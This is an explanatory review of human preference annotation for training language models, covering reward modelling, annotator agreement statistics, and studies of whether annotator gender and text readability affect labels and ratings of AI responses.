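# Annotator gender, text readability and noise in human preference data

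## What is preference annotation, and when is variation in it noise?

Preference annotation is the collection of human judgements about which of two or more responses from a language model is best. Developers use the judgements of these annotators, who are often paid contractors, to train models to give answers that people like. The method suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone or clarity, and people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. It also carries the annotators' tastes and habits into the training data. An annotator's gender may affect a choice, and so may the text's readability. Deciding whether such influences are noise requires knowing how a choice becomes a training signal and why two choices can differ.

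### From one choice to a trained model

In *Lecture 2* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Lambert gives an example of preference annotation. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says only that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks A, and the training set gains the prompt with A as the "chosen" response and B as the "rejected" one.

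"Chosen" means only that an annotator preferred a response to the alternatives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that all the responses may be wrong, and the chosen one merely less wrong. The label also often omits how strong the preference was. In some early work at Anthropic, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each answer to a binary label before training.

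The pairs then train a reward model. This is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator will choose A. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model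 to make these penalties small across the dataset, which pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected responses down.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this sequence to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Annotators preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The team acknowledged that the training had captured the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its own contractors and researchers.

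A newer method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices within each pair, without a separate reward model. Many teams now replace some human judgements with AI judgements, and the proportion of each in the latest models is not public. Where human choices are used, one score has to combine helpfulness, tone, format and length, and Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that it also reflects the annotator's psychology and culture.

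### How far annotators agree

Two annotators who see the same pair often choose differently. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward-model design, puts the usual rate of agreement at 60–75%. Such percentages overstate how consistent annotators are, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people choosing between two options by coin toss would agree half the time, and chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give an example in which one of two labels applies 95% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5% of items.

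Chance-corrected measures deal with this. The most flexible of them is Krippendorff's alpha, which accepts any number of annotators, missing judgements and several kinds of scale. Its definition is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four items, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and six are 1, and pairing those labels at random would give an expected disagreement of 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.1, which indicates almost no reliability even though Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items.

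An alpha near 0.4 means that annotators disagree about 60% as often as they would by chance. With two equally common labels, chance disagreement is 50%, so the annotators differ on about 30% of pairs. The labels still carry signal, but about three in ten would change if a different annotator had labeled the pair.

That is poor by the usual standards. Researchers commonly ask for 0.8, and Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, called a value of 0.76 "modest". But those standards come from content analysis, where trained observers apply the same instructions to the same material and should reach the same result. Nobody has shown that two people should like the same answer. A low alpha in preference data may reflect careless work or differences in what people want, and alpha alone is not enough to tell which.

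### Noise, bias and difference of view

Random noise is variation with no consistent direction, and it shrinks when many judgements are averaged. The clearest evidence of it comes from asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), not far from a coin toss. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement between people also appears when one person judges the same pair twice.

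Systematic bias is a consistent shift that averaging does not remove. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), for example, three annotators scored the same outputs and gave mean ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Correlations between their scores were weak but positive, at about 0.17, because correlation is unaffected when one person scores everything higher. Alpha, which penalises such shifts, was 0.014. In a pairwise choice, a uniformly generous annotator does little harm because the generosity benefits both responses and cancels out. Bias matters for preference data when it concerns a feature on which the two responses differ. Lambert's textbook lists length, formatting and "prefix bias", in which the opening of a response has too much influence on the verdict. If most annotators share such a bias, hiring more of them does not remove it.

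A legitimate difference of view is a stable disagreement in which neither side has made a mistake. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which season is best, with "fall" and "summer" as the two responses. More annotators would measure the split more precisely but would not remove it. Judgements of writing can differ in the same way. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), alpha for readers' preferences was only 0.07, but a regression of their overall choices on their ratings of separate qualities suggested that they weighed those qualities differently rather than choosing at random. The texts were also close in quality, so differences in taste could affect the choices more.

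The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. This looks like pure noise, because there was hardly anything to have a preference about. They also warn that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, so both may answer consistently while answering different questions.

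Inconsistent annotators can also give systematically higher or lower ratings than consistent ones. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators who treated similar prompts consistently with those who did not. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. This is evidence against the idea that some groups of annotators are noisier than others, but it leaves open whether some groups give systematically higher or lower ratings.

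Most preference datasets don't show why labels vary, because they record only one annotator's binary label for each pair. If the longer response wins in 600 of 1,000 similar pairs, it may have been better every time, with annotators choosing wrongly at random in 40% of cases. The two responses may instead have been equally good, with a shared bias towards length leading annotators to pick the longer one more often. Or six in ten annotators may always prefer detail while the other four always prefer brevity. The data would be the same in each case, and the 400 labels for the shorter response would look like dissent from a majority.

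Asking the same person to judge a pair again would show whether their preference is stable, and asking several people would show whether they disagree. Neither check exposes a bias that all annotators share, because a shared bias makes them agree. Both checks also require new data. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had to re-annotate pairs from a dataset with one annotator per item before it could compute agreement, and obtained an alpha of 0.25.

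### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence that disagreement has causes. The team obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets previously released only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators chose between the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs separately on a five-point scale, and the team inferred preferences from the difference in ratings. Agreement, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

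Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs on which every annotator had given a tie or only a slight preference. The remaining pairs on which annotators disagreed about the better response made up 39% of all MultiPref pairs and 24% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. They read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

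| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
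| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length is the largest category in both datasets. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response has 356 words while the other has 53. In another pair, which illustrates complexity, the two responses explain Schrödinger's cat for readers with different backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, length and vague prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that individual preference accounts for most of them.

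The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. Random choices would not cluster around length and format in this way, so much of the disagreement is clearly not random. But the researchers assigned the causes by reading the texts, without asking the annotators why they had chosen as they did. When three members of the team labelled the same new samples, their agreement reached a kappa of just under 0.6. The selection also left out the pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, and the repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that noise is worst on those pairs. A label such as "length" also does not separate the legitimate preference of a reader who needs the detail from the bias of one who assumes a longer text took more effort.

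### Two kinds of gender bias, and the double role of readability

"Gender bias" in preference data can mean two things. An annotator-gender effect is a difference in how women, men and non-binary annotators judge the same text. For example, women might choose the shorter of two explanations of a sorting algorithm more often than men do, even though neither explanation mentions gender. A gendered-content bias is a tendency to favour or overlook a response because of how it mentions or portrays a gender, whatever the annotator's own gender. If women and men preferred a story about a male surgeon to the same story about a female one at the same rate, there would be a gendered-content bias but no annotator-gender effect.

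Testing for an effect of annotator gender requires different data from testing for an effect of gendered content. The first test needs a record of each annotator's gender and enough annotators in each group that one person's habits are not mistaken for the group's. The second needs pairs that differ only in their gendered wording. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on Winogender, a set of sentences used to test how models connect pronouns with occupations, and found no significant improvement over GPT-3. This result concerns how the model handles gendered content, so it cannot be used to infer whether the female and male contractors had chosen differently. Both effects can also occur together, when women and men react differently to the same portrayal.

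If annotators' preferences differ by gender, that might reflect bias or a legitimate difference of view, and whether to correct for it depends partly on which it is.

Readability is how easily a given reader can follow a text; formulas estimate it from features such as sentence and word length. It is often part of quality, since an explanation fails if its reader cannot follow it. In an experiment for *DMoERM*, annotators scored readability as one of five components of good writing, alongside logic and richness of content. Readability becomes a confound, a feature that varies together with the one under study, when researchers want to isolate something else. Easier responses may also be shorter, better laid out or more accurate, and annotators may be responding to any of these. In the sky example, the chosen response has the technical term and harder vocabulary, while the rejected one is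 easy to read but has little content. A researcher who collected many such pairs and measured only word length would wrongly conclude that annotators like difficult text, when they actually liked the chosen responses for explaining something.

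## Do women and men label text differently?

Preference datasets seldom record who made each choice, so they can seldom show whether women and men choose differently. Studies of ordinary text labelling offer better measurements, because many people rate the same texts for qualities such as offensiveness or politeness and the researchers know each person's gender. Most of these studies have found little or no average difference between women and men. The main exceptions concern toxic and hateful text, where studies disagree about which gender rates more harshly.

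### POPQUORN and its reanalysis

POPQUORN is the broadest of these datasets. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected its 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people through Prolific, a recruitment platform that can match a sample to the US population by sex, age and race. Of these annotators, 262 rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments and 506 rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Another 459 answered questions about short passages by highlighting the answer in the text. The remaining 257 rewrote emails to make them more polite, but Pei and Jurgens give no results by gender for this task.

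For the other three tasks, they ran a mixed-effects regression. This gives every text its own baseline, so that a group does not look harsh just because it rated nastier comments. It estimates how much each group's ratings differ from those of a reference group, holding the other traits constant. The reference groups were men, Asian annotators, the youngest adults and people with a high-school education. In the table below, an asterisk marks coefficients with p < 0.05, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the groups did not differ. F1 measures the overlap between the words an annotator highlighted and the official answer.

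| Group | Offensiveness (1–5) | Politeness (1–5) | Question answering (F1, 0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.022 | −0.042* | −0.031* |
| Non-binary annotators | −0.235* | −0.048 | 0.008 |
| Black annotators | 0.184* | 0.192* | −0.092* |
| Hispanic annotators | −0.405* | 0.057 | −0.149* |
| White annotators | −0.104* | 0.060* | −0.062* |
| Age group furthest from the youngest | 0.309* (60–64) | 0.305* (50–54) | 0.116* (50–54) |
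| College degree | −0.015 | −0.145* | 0.027 |
| Graduate degree | 0.052 | −0.135* | 0.060* |

Women and men did not differ reliably in their offensiveness ratings (p = 0.287). Women rated emails as slightly less polite (p = 0.002), but the education coefficients were more than three times as large, and the largest age coefficient was seven times as large. Women also scored slightly lower on question answering (p = 0.017). This may not reflect weaker comprehension, because when Pei and Jurgens examined a sample of imperfect answers, they found that people had mostly located the right answer but highlighted too many words around it.

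Non-binary annotators gave clearly lower offensiveness ratings than men, by almost a quarter of a point. Pei and Jurgens do not say how many non-binary annotators there were, but it must have been few, because the standard error of the non-binary coefficient (0.060) is three times that of the coefficient for women (0.020). If women and men each made up about half of the sample, standard errors of that size suggest seven or eight non-binary annotators.

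The asterisks have a more serious problem. Each person rated about 50 comments, and the original regression treated one woman's 50 ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence about women. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the offensiveness analysis with a baseline for each annotator as well as one for each comment. The coefficients hardly moved, but the standard errors grew to about three and a half times their former size, and all the significant demographic effects, including those for race and age, lost significance. The coefficient for women became −0.015 (p = 0.84) and the one for non-binary annotators −0.229 (p = 0.29).

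With a standard error of 0.072, the POPQUORN data fit anything from women rating comments 0.16 points lower than men to 0.13 points higher. They therefore rule out a large average difference between women's and men's offensiveness ratings, but not a small one. The politeness result is probably fragile too. Maurer and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, but if its standard error grew in the same proportion, it would be larger than the coefficient.

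Even if real, a uniform shift of this kind would matter little for preference annotation, because it cancels out when an annotator compares two texts.

### Sentiment, word similarity and inference

Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, looked for gender differences in four existing datasets. Suitable datasets were hard to find because most of the 16 research teams that replied to their enquiries had never collected annotators' demographics. The study's main test compared the distributions of women's and men's labels. The researchers then reassigned the annotators to the two groups at random, up to 10,000 times, to see how often chance produced a gap as large. Because this test reassigns annotators rather than individual ratings, it avoids the problem in the original POPQUORN analysis.

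Men and women differed significantly on only one task, sentiment labelling. In that dataset, with 736 men and 744 women, men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose neutral or one of the extremes (p = 0.021). The difference in word similarity ratings was just short of significance (p = 0.053), even though the dataset's creators had deliberately included word pairs that women and men tend to associate differently. There was no sign of a difference in judgements of how related two words are (p = 0.79) or whether a writer is committed to a statement (p = 0.76).

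In the last dataset, three men and three women rated the emotions in news headlines. The men seemed more likely to report no emotion, but the shuffling test indicated that one or two people with extreme habits could explain the pattern. Biester and colleagues also checked whether women agreed more with other women than with men, and found no significant difference in any of the tasks.

The sentiment result deserves some caution because Biester and colleagues chose which labels to compare after looking at charts of the same data, which makes a low p-value more likely. The difference is also in how people use the rating scale, and an annotator who avoids extreme ratings may still rank two texts in the same order as one who uses them often.

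### Toxic and hateful text

Gender differences appear more often when annotators judge toxicity. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people. Women rated those five 0.32 standard deviations more offensive than men did, and 0.34 standard deviations more racist. These are small to moderate effects by the usual conventions.

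Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and ten workers rated the toxicity of each comment on a five-level scale. Women's scores averaged 0.043 points lower than men's. Women also agreed with one another slightly less than men did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.468 against 0.494).

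Binns and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on women's and men's labels and tested each on both sets. Classifiers trained on men's labels caught 46% of the comments that men had judged toxic and 42% of those that women had judged toxic. Those trained on women's labels caught 47% and 43%. Switching the gender of the training labels therefore changed the result by about one percentage point, while switching the gender of the test labels changed it by four. Women's judgements were harder to predict in both cases, perhaps because women agreed less with one another. These figures indicate that the classifiers were more likely to miss comments that women found toxic, although Binns and colleagues describe the opposite error, flagging speech that women found inoffensive.

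Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, studied the same Wikipedia project and found no effect of training on one gender's labels. They used labels for whether a comment contained a personal attack, selected 5,501 comments that at least six women and six men had judged, and trained 20 classifiers on each gender's labels. The two sets of classifiers performed about equally well on a mixed test set (p = 0.83), whereas annotators' first language, age and education all made a significant difference. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suspect that their result conflicts with that of Binns and colleagues because of the nature of the annotation task, and suggest applying their method to the project's toxicity labels. Still, in both studies, the gender of the people who supplied the training labels hardly changed what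 the classifier could do, and women agreed with one another less than men did.

Excell and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection*, report a slightly larger effect. Their toxicity models performed 1.8% better when trained only on women's labels than when trained only on men's. Removing all offensive words from the training data cut their measure of bias in the model by 55.5%, which suggests that women's and men's labels differed most over strong language.

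### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of judgement annotators are asked to make. They can use a shared knowledge of English to decide whether two words are similar, but they draw on moral and political views to decide whether a joke about AIDS in Africa is racist. Biester and colleagues add that people may read hate speech differently depending on whether they belong to the group it targets. The review of earlier work in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) supports this, reporting that demographic effects seem strongest when the content of a text matches the annotator's identity, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic posts.

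If women and men label text differently, the gap should be widest for text about women, but the evidence for that is mixed. In a dataset of online comments, Maurer and colleagues found signs that women give higher toxicity ratings than men to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that annotators who were not women rated content targeting women as more toxic than women did. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant effect of gender on judgements of sexist tweets. A 2018 German study, in which 40 women and 40 men judged 400 assertions about women, has been cited as evidence for both sides. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) cites it as showing that women and men judge consistently, especially when the misogyny is extreme, while Biester and colleagues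 cite it as a case of gender differences.

An effect that depends on whom the text targets would matter more for preference data than a general shift would. If only one of two responses contains a slur against women, and women object to it more than men do, the two groups will choose differently. But Maurer and colleagues found their effect while screening hundreds of possible ones. When they split the annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the effects that stood out appeared in both, so the finding is best treated as a hypothesis for a study designed to test it.

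With enough ratings, researchers can measure a gap precisely even when it is too small to matter. Binns and colleagues had so many that they could measure a gap of 0.043 points to within 0.005. Small studies can miss real effects. In a second study by Sap and colleagues, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, gender did not significantly predict how people rated anti-Black posts. But with 173 people, an effect of 0.32 standard deviations would be only about twice its standard error, and could easily fail to reach significance once the researchers corrected for running many tests.

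Such corrections matter because every additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. Biester and colleagues ran 11 tests of label distributions. Without a correction, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 43% if the tests were independent and no real differences existed. They applied a correction, as did Sap and colleagues for their exploratory comparisons. Pei and Jurgens report 48 coefficients across their three regressions and mention no correction, so two or three asterisks could be due to chance even if their standard errors were right.

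Annotators' beliefs also help explain their ratings. In the larger study by Sap and colleagues, scores on a scale of racist beliefs correlated at −0.51 with offensiveness ratings of the anti-Black posts and at −0.57 with racism ratings. Those beliefs can account for about 26% and 33% of the variation between annotators, compared with about 3% for gender in each case. Gender may predict ratings partly because it is correlated with such attitudes, since earlier research that Sap and colleagues cite found that men tend to value free speech more and women tend to see more harm in hate speech. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) also found that annotators' attitudes affected how well classifiers could predict their labels for texts about gender-based violence.

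This would help explain why the gender gap changes from study to study. A study might find no gap among young, politically liberal women and men, and a large gap between liberal women and conservative men, but neither result would apply to women and men in general.

### From group averages to individuals

Labels vary far more among people of the same gender than between the average woman and the average man. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) used a dataset in which 348 annotators each judged about 57 English tweets. The share that each person called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%. Some of this spread arose because different groups of annotators saw different tweets, but no known gender difference is nearly as large.

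The gap of 0.32 standard deviations that Sap and colleagues found is among the largest in this literature. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen woman would rate the anti-Black posts higher than a randomly chosen man would in about 59% of pairings, compared with 50% by chance. For the politeness gap in POPQUORN, assuming that ratings of the same email have a standard deviation of one point, the man's rating would be higher in about 51% of pairings, barely better than chance. A researcher would need about 4,500 independent ratings from each gender for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error.

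Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured this limit in three datasets, including POPQUORN. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text, or more than 2.6% in POPQUORN. Pairs of annotators agreed on 63–71% of labels overall, and sharing a demographic group changed that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

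They explain the pattern by dividing each label into three parts: a baseline for the text, a shift associated with the annotator's demographic profile, and a personal remainder that the profile cannot predict. If a model tries to predict the average label of n annotators, then

expected squared error = error in predicting the baseline and shifts + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of the personal remainder. For one annotator, n is 1 and the remainder usually swamps the demographic shift. For 100 annotators it contributes only a hundredth as much, while a shift that they all share stays the same size.

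Wang and colleagues gave language models the annotators' demographic profiles, including gender. Balanced accuracy in predicting one person's label barely changed, from 0.587 to at most 0.589, but the squared error in predicting the average label for a text fell from 0.191 to about 0.13. Not all of that gain came from information about how groups differ, because the profiles also made the models less likely to predict that everyone agreed. Still, in any large collection of human judgements, a shift too small to notice in one annotator can remain in the average of thousands, and reward models learn from collections of that size.

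## Do women and men prefer different AI responses, and does gendered wording sway them?

Researchers know less about how women and men judge a language model's answers than about how they label ordinary text. The clearest gender difference is in what people ask about, with women and non-binary people raising some subjects more often than men do. Women and men probably also differ somewhat when they rate whether a chatbot's reply is safe, though the size and even the direction of that gap seem to vary with ethnicity. The main studies establish no gender difference in which of two answers people judge better, the judgement that matters most in preference annotation. However, they could easily have missed one, because they either let participants talk about different things or left gender out of the analysis.

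### What PRISM measured

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) pairs ratings of AI answers with detailed information about the people who gave them. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, including samples meant to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. About 48% were women, 50% men and 2% non-binary. All of them completed a survey, and 1,396 then talked to language models in late 2023, producing 8,011 conversations with 21 models, ranging from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to small open models such as Zephyr-7B.

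The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial. The participant typed an opening message, and up to four randomly chosen models answered it. The participant then rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. To keep length from driving the ratings, the researchers told the models to write about 50 words, but longer answers still scored higher, by about 2.7 points per 100 extra characters.

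PRISM therefore contains ratings rather than pairwise choices, but ratings of four answers to the same message can be turned into six comparisons.

Different people often rated the same answer very differently. In 40 cases, two or more people rated the same answer to the same message, and their highest and lowest ratings were 35 points apart on average. One of Claude's replies to "Hello" got 1 point from one participant and 100 from another. In 44 other cases, two or three models gave the same person identical answers, and that person's ratings differed by only 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. The 5.8-point average probably understates random noise, because people saw the identical answers side by side and could match the sliders. Even so, people disagree so much about the same answer that a modest difference between women and men would be hard to detect.

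### Topic or taste?

Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages into 22 topics, leaving about 30% unsorted. For each topic, they estimated how much more or less likely each demographic group was to raise it, holding constant the other traits and the type of conversation. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Women wrote 168 of the 286 messages on this topic (59%), and non-binary people wrote 14, a fifth of their messages. Across all topics and traits, 73 of 638 demographic coefficients were significant at the 99% level, whereas chance would produce about six.

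Such differences in topic confound comparisons of the groups' favourite models. In PRISM, answers containing a refusal scored 9 points lower than other answers of similar length and format. Suppose one model often refuses to discuss gender identity. Women ask about it more, so they would get more refusals and give that model a lower average rating than men would, even if both groups disliked each refusal equally. Researchers could mistake that gap for a difference in taste.

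The gender topic alone can't have had much effect on the gap between women's and men's average ratings. It made up 3.6% of all conversations, or about 4.4% of women's and at most 2.6% of men's if women and men held conversations in proportion to their numbers in the sample. Even if a model scored 20 points lower on this topic than on others, the gap would change by less than half a point.

Differences within a topic may matter more. The software grouped questions about equal pay with a message asking how to support a younger brother who was exploring his gender expression, though a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

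Comparing women's and men's ratings of the same model on the same topic removes part of the problem. In an appendix, PRISM charts men's average rating minus women's for each combination of topic and model, and warns that many combinations involve only a few people. On the gender topic, each model has only about 51 ratings, about 30 of them from women. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the gap between women's and men's averages would have to be about 17 points to reach twice its standard error. Across all 462 combinations, more than 20 gaps would exceed twice their standard error by chance.

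Kirk and colleagues do not estimate an overall effect of gender on ratings. Their one regression of ratings uses features of the text, such as length, lists and refusals, but no demographic traits, and it explains less than 6% of the variation. They report that ratings differed only slightly between demographic groups, but two groups with the same average rating can still rank the models differently.

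The ranking differences they highlight are geographical. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because which of the top ten models came first often varied between random samples of 100 participants.

### When only men choose the model

Kirk and colleagues also examined how other people rate a model chosen by one group. They drew 100 men at random from the US sample and found the model those men had rated highest on average. They then checked how the whole US sample and everyone who was not a man had rated that model. They repeated the draw many times and compared the results with those from 100-person panels drawn from the whole US sample. They used the men's ratings only to choose one of the 21 existing models, not to train any.

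Such a choice can hurt the people left out. In an invented example, men give model X an average rating of 70 and model Y 66, while women give X 60 and Y 66. A panel of men picks X, so women get a model they rate six points below the alternative. A panel with equal numbers of women and men gives X an average of 65 and Y 66, and picks Y.

In the US sample, all-male panels produced worse outcomes for the population as a whole than mixed panels did. The comparison uses a strict standard called first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that a mixed panel was at least as likely to reach any given average rating. Drawing the panel only from men also tended to lower the ratings given by people who were not men. The pattern was similar in the UK sample, and when the researchers measured how often people picked a model over the others on the screen, which doesn't depend on how generously they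 use the slider. The researchers chart the distribution of outcomes rather than report an average loss in points.

The experiment is stronger evidence that the choice of panel matters than that women and men have different tastes. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate preferences from topics, since the men may have picked the model that was best at the topics men discuss. They also warn that the samples are small and that some of the differences may be due to chance. The experiment had no panel of women, so it cannot show whether men are worse than women at choosing for others.

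Panels of 100 white people appeared to produce better outcomes for the US population as a whole than representative panels did, but worse outcomes for people who were not white. Small mixed panels were more likely than large ones to pick a poor model. No panel could have satisfied everyone, because even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the models shown.

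A more direct experiment would train models on feedback from different groups and have other groups judge the results. Kirk and colleagues call this ideal, and Ali and colleagues later came closer to it with ratings from the United States and Germany.

### Pairwise choices on a larger scale

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used the HUMAINE framework to collect pairwise choices among 28 models from 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant chose a topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose the better model overall or called a tie, then compared the two on four separate qualities.

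The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups. The first step is to calculate model A's advantage over model B for a given participant:

advantage = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustment for A − adjustment for B) / √3

A model's skill is the same for everyone. Its adjustment is the sum of three terms, one each for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics, and dividing by √3 keeps the three together on the same scale as one. If η is the advantage and ν is the tendency to call ties, then

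P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Because only the difference between the two adjustments counts, a group's general generosity cancels out.

Age affected model rankings most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth.

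Petrova and colleagues did not analyze gender, which they list with education and socioeconomic status as a possible extension. Age mattered most among the three traits they did analyze, but the study does not show that it matters more than gender. The age differences may also partly reflect differences in topic, as in PRISM. Each comparison is fair because both models receive the same messages, but a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old may still be comparing the models on different tasks.

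### The same dilemmas for everyone

Topic stops being a problem when everyone judges the same material. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 2,262 everyday dilemmas of the kind people bring to a chatbot. In one, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team asks whether to admit the fear or hide it. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550, most of them in the United States or the United Kingdom, said which of two actions was preferable.

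In each dilemma, one action expressed a trait, such as empathy, and the other went against it. The table shows how often annotators preferred the action that expressed the trait, with a neutral answer counting as half a vote for each action.

| Trait | Women | Men | Ages 18–34 | Ages 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
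| Empathy | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% |

Women and men were within two percentage points of each other on every trait. The largest gap was on empathy, where women chose the empathetic action slightly less often. With 3,675 judgements from women and 3,958 from men, a two-point gap is less than twice its standard error, even before allowing for each person having judged about 40 dilemmas. The age gap on empathy is larger, although Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the rates as consistent across all groups. Annotators in the "other" gender category gave only 37 judgements on empathy, too few for a useful comparison.

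This is good evidence against a large, general difference in the advice that women and men favour. It is weaker evidence about preference annotation, because the annotators chose between two courses of action rather than two AI responses, which might also differ in tone, length or layout. Differences between women and men could also cancel out in averages over hundreds of dilemmas. If women chose the empathetic action more often than men in family dilemmas and less often in work dilemmas, the overall rates could still match.

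### Is the chatbot's reply safe?

In text labelling, gender differences appeared most often in judgements of toxicity. The closest equivalent for AI responses is a judgement of safety. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains safety judgements of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe responses. Annotators answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "unsafe" answer made the overall label unsafe. In the part of the dataset with 350 conversations, just over 60% of overall labels were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

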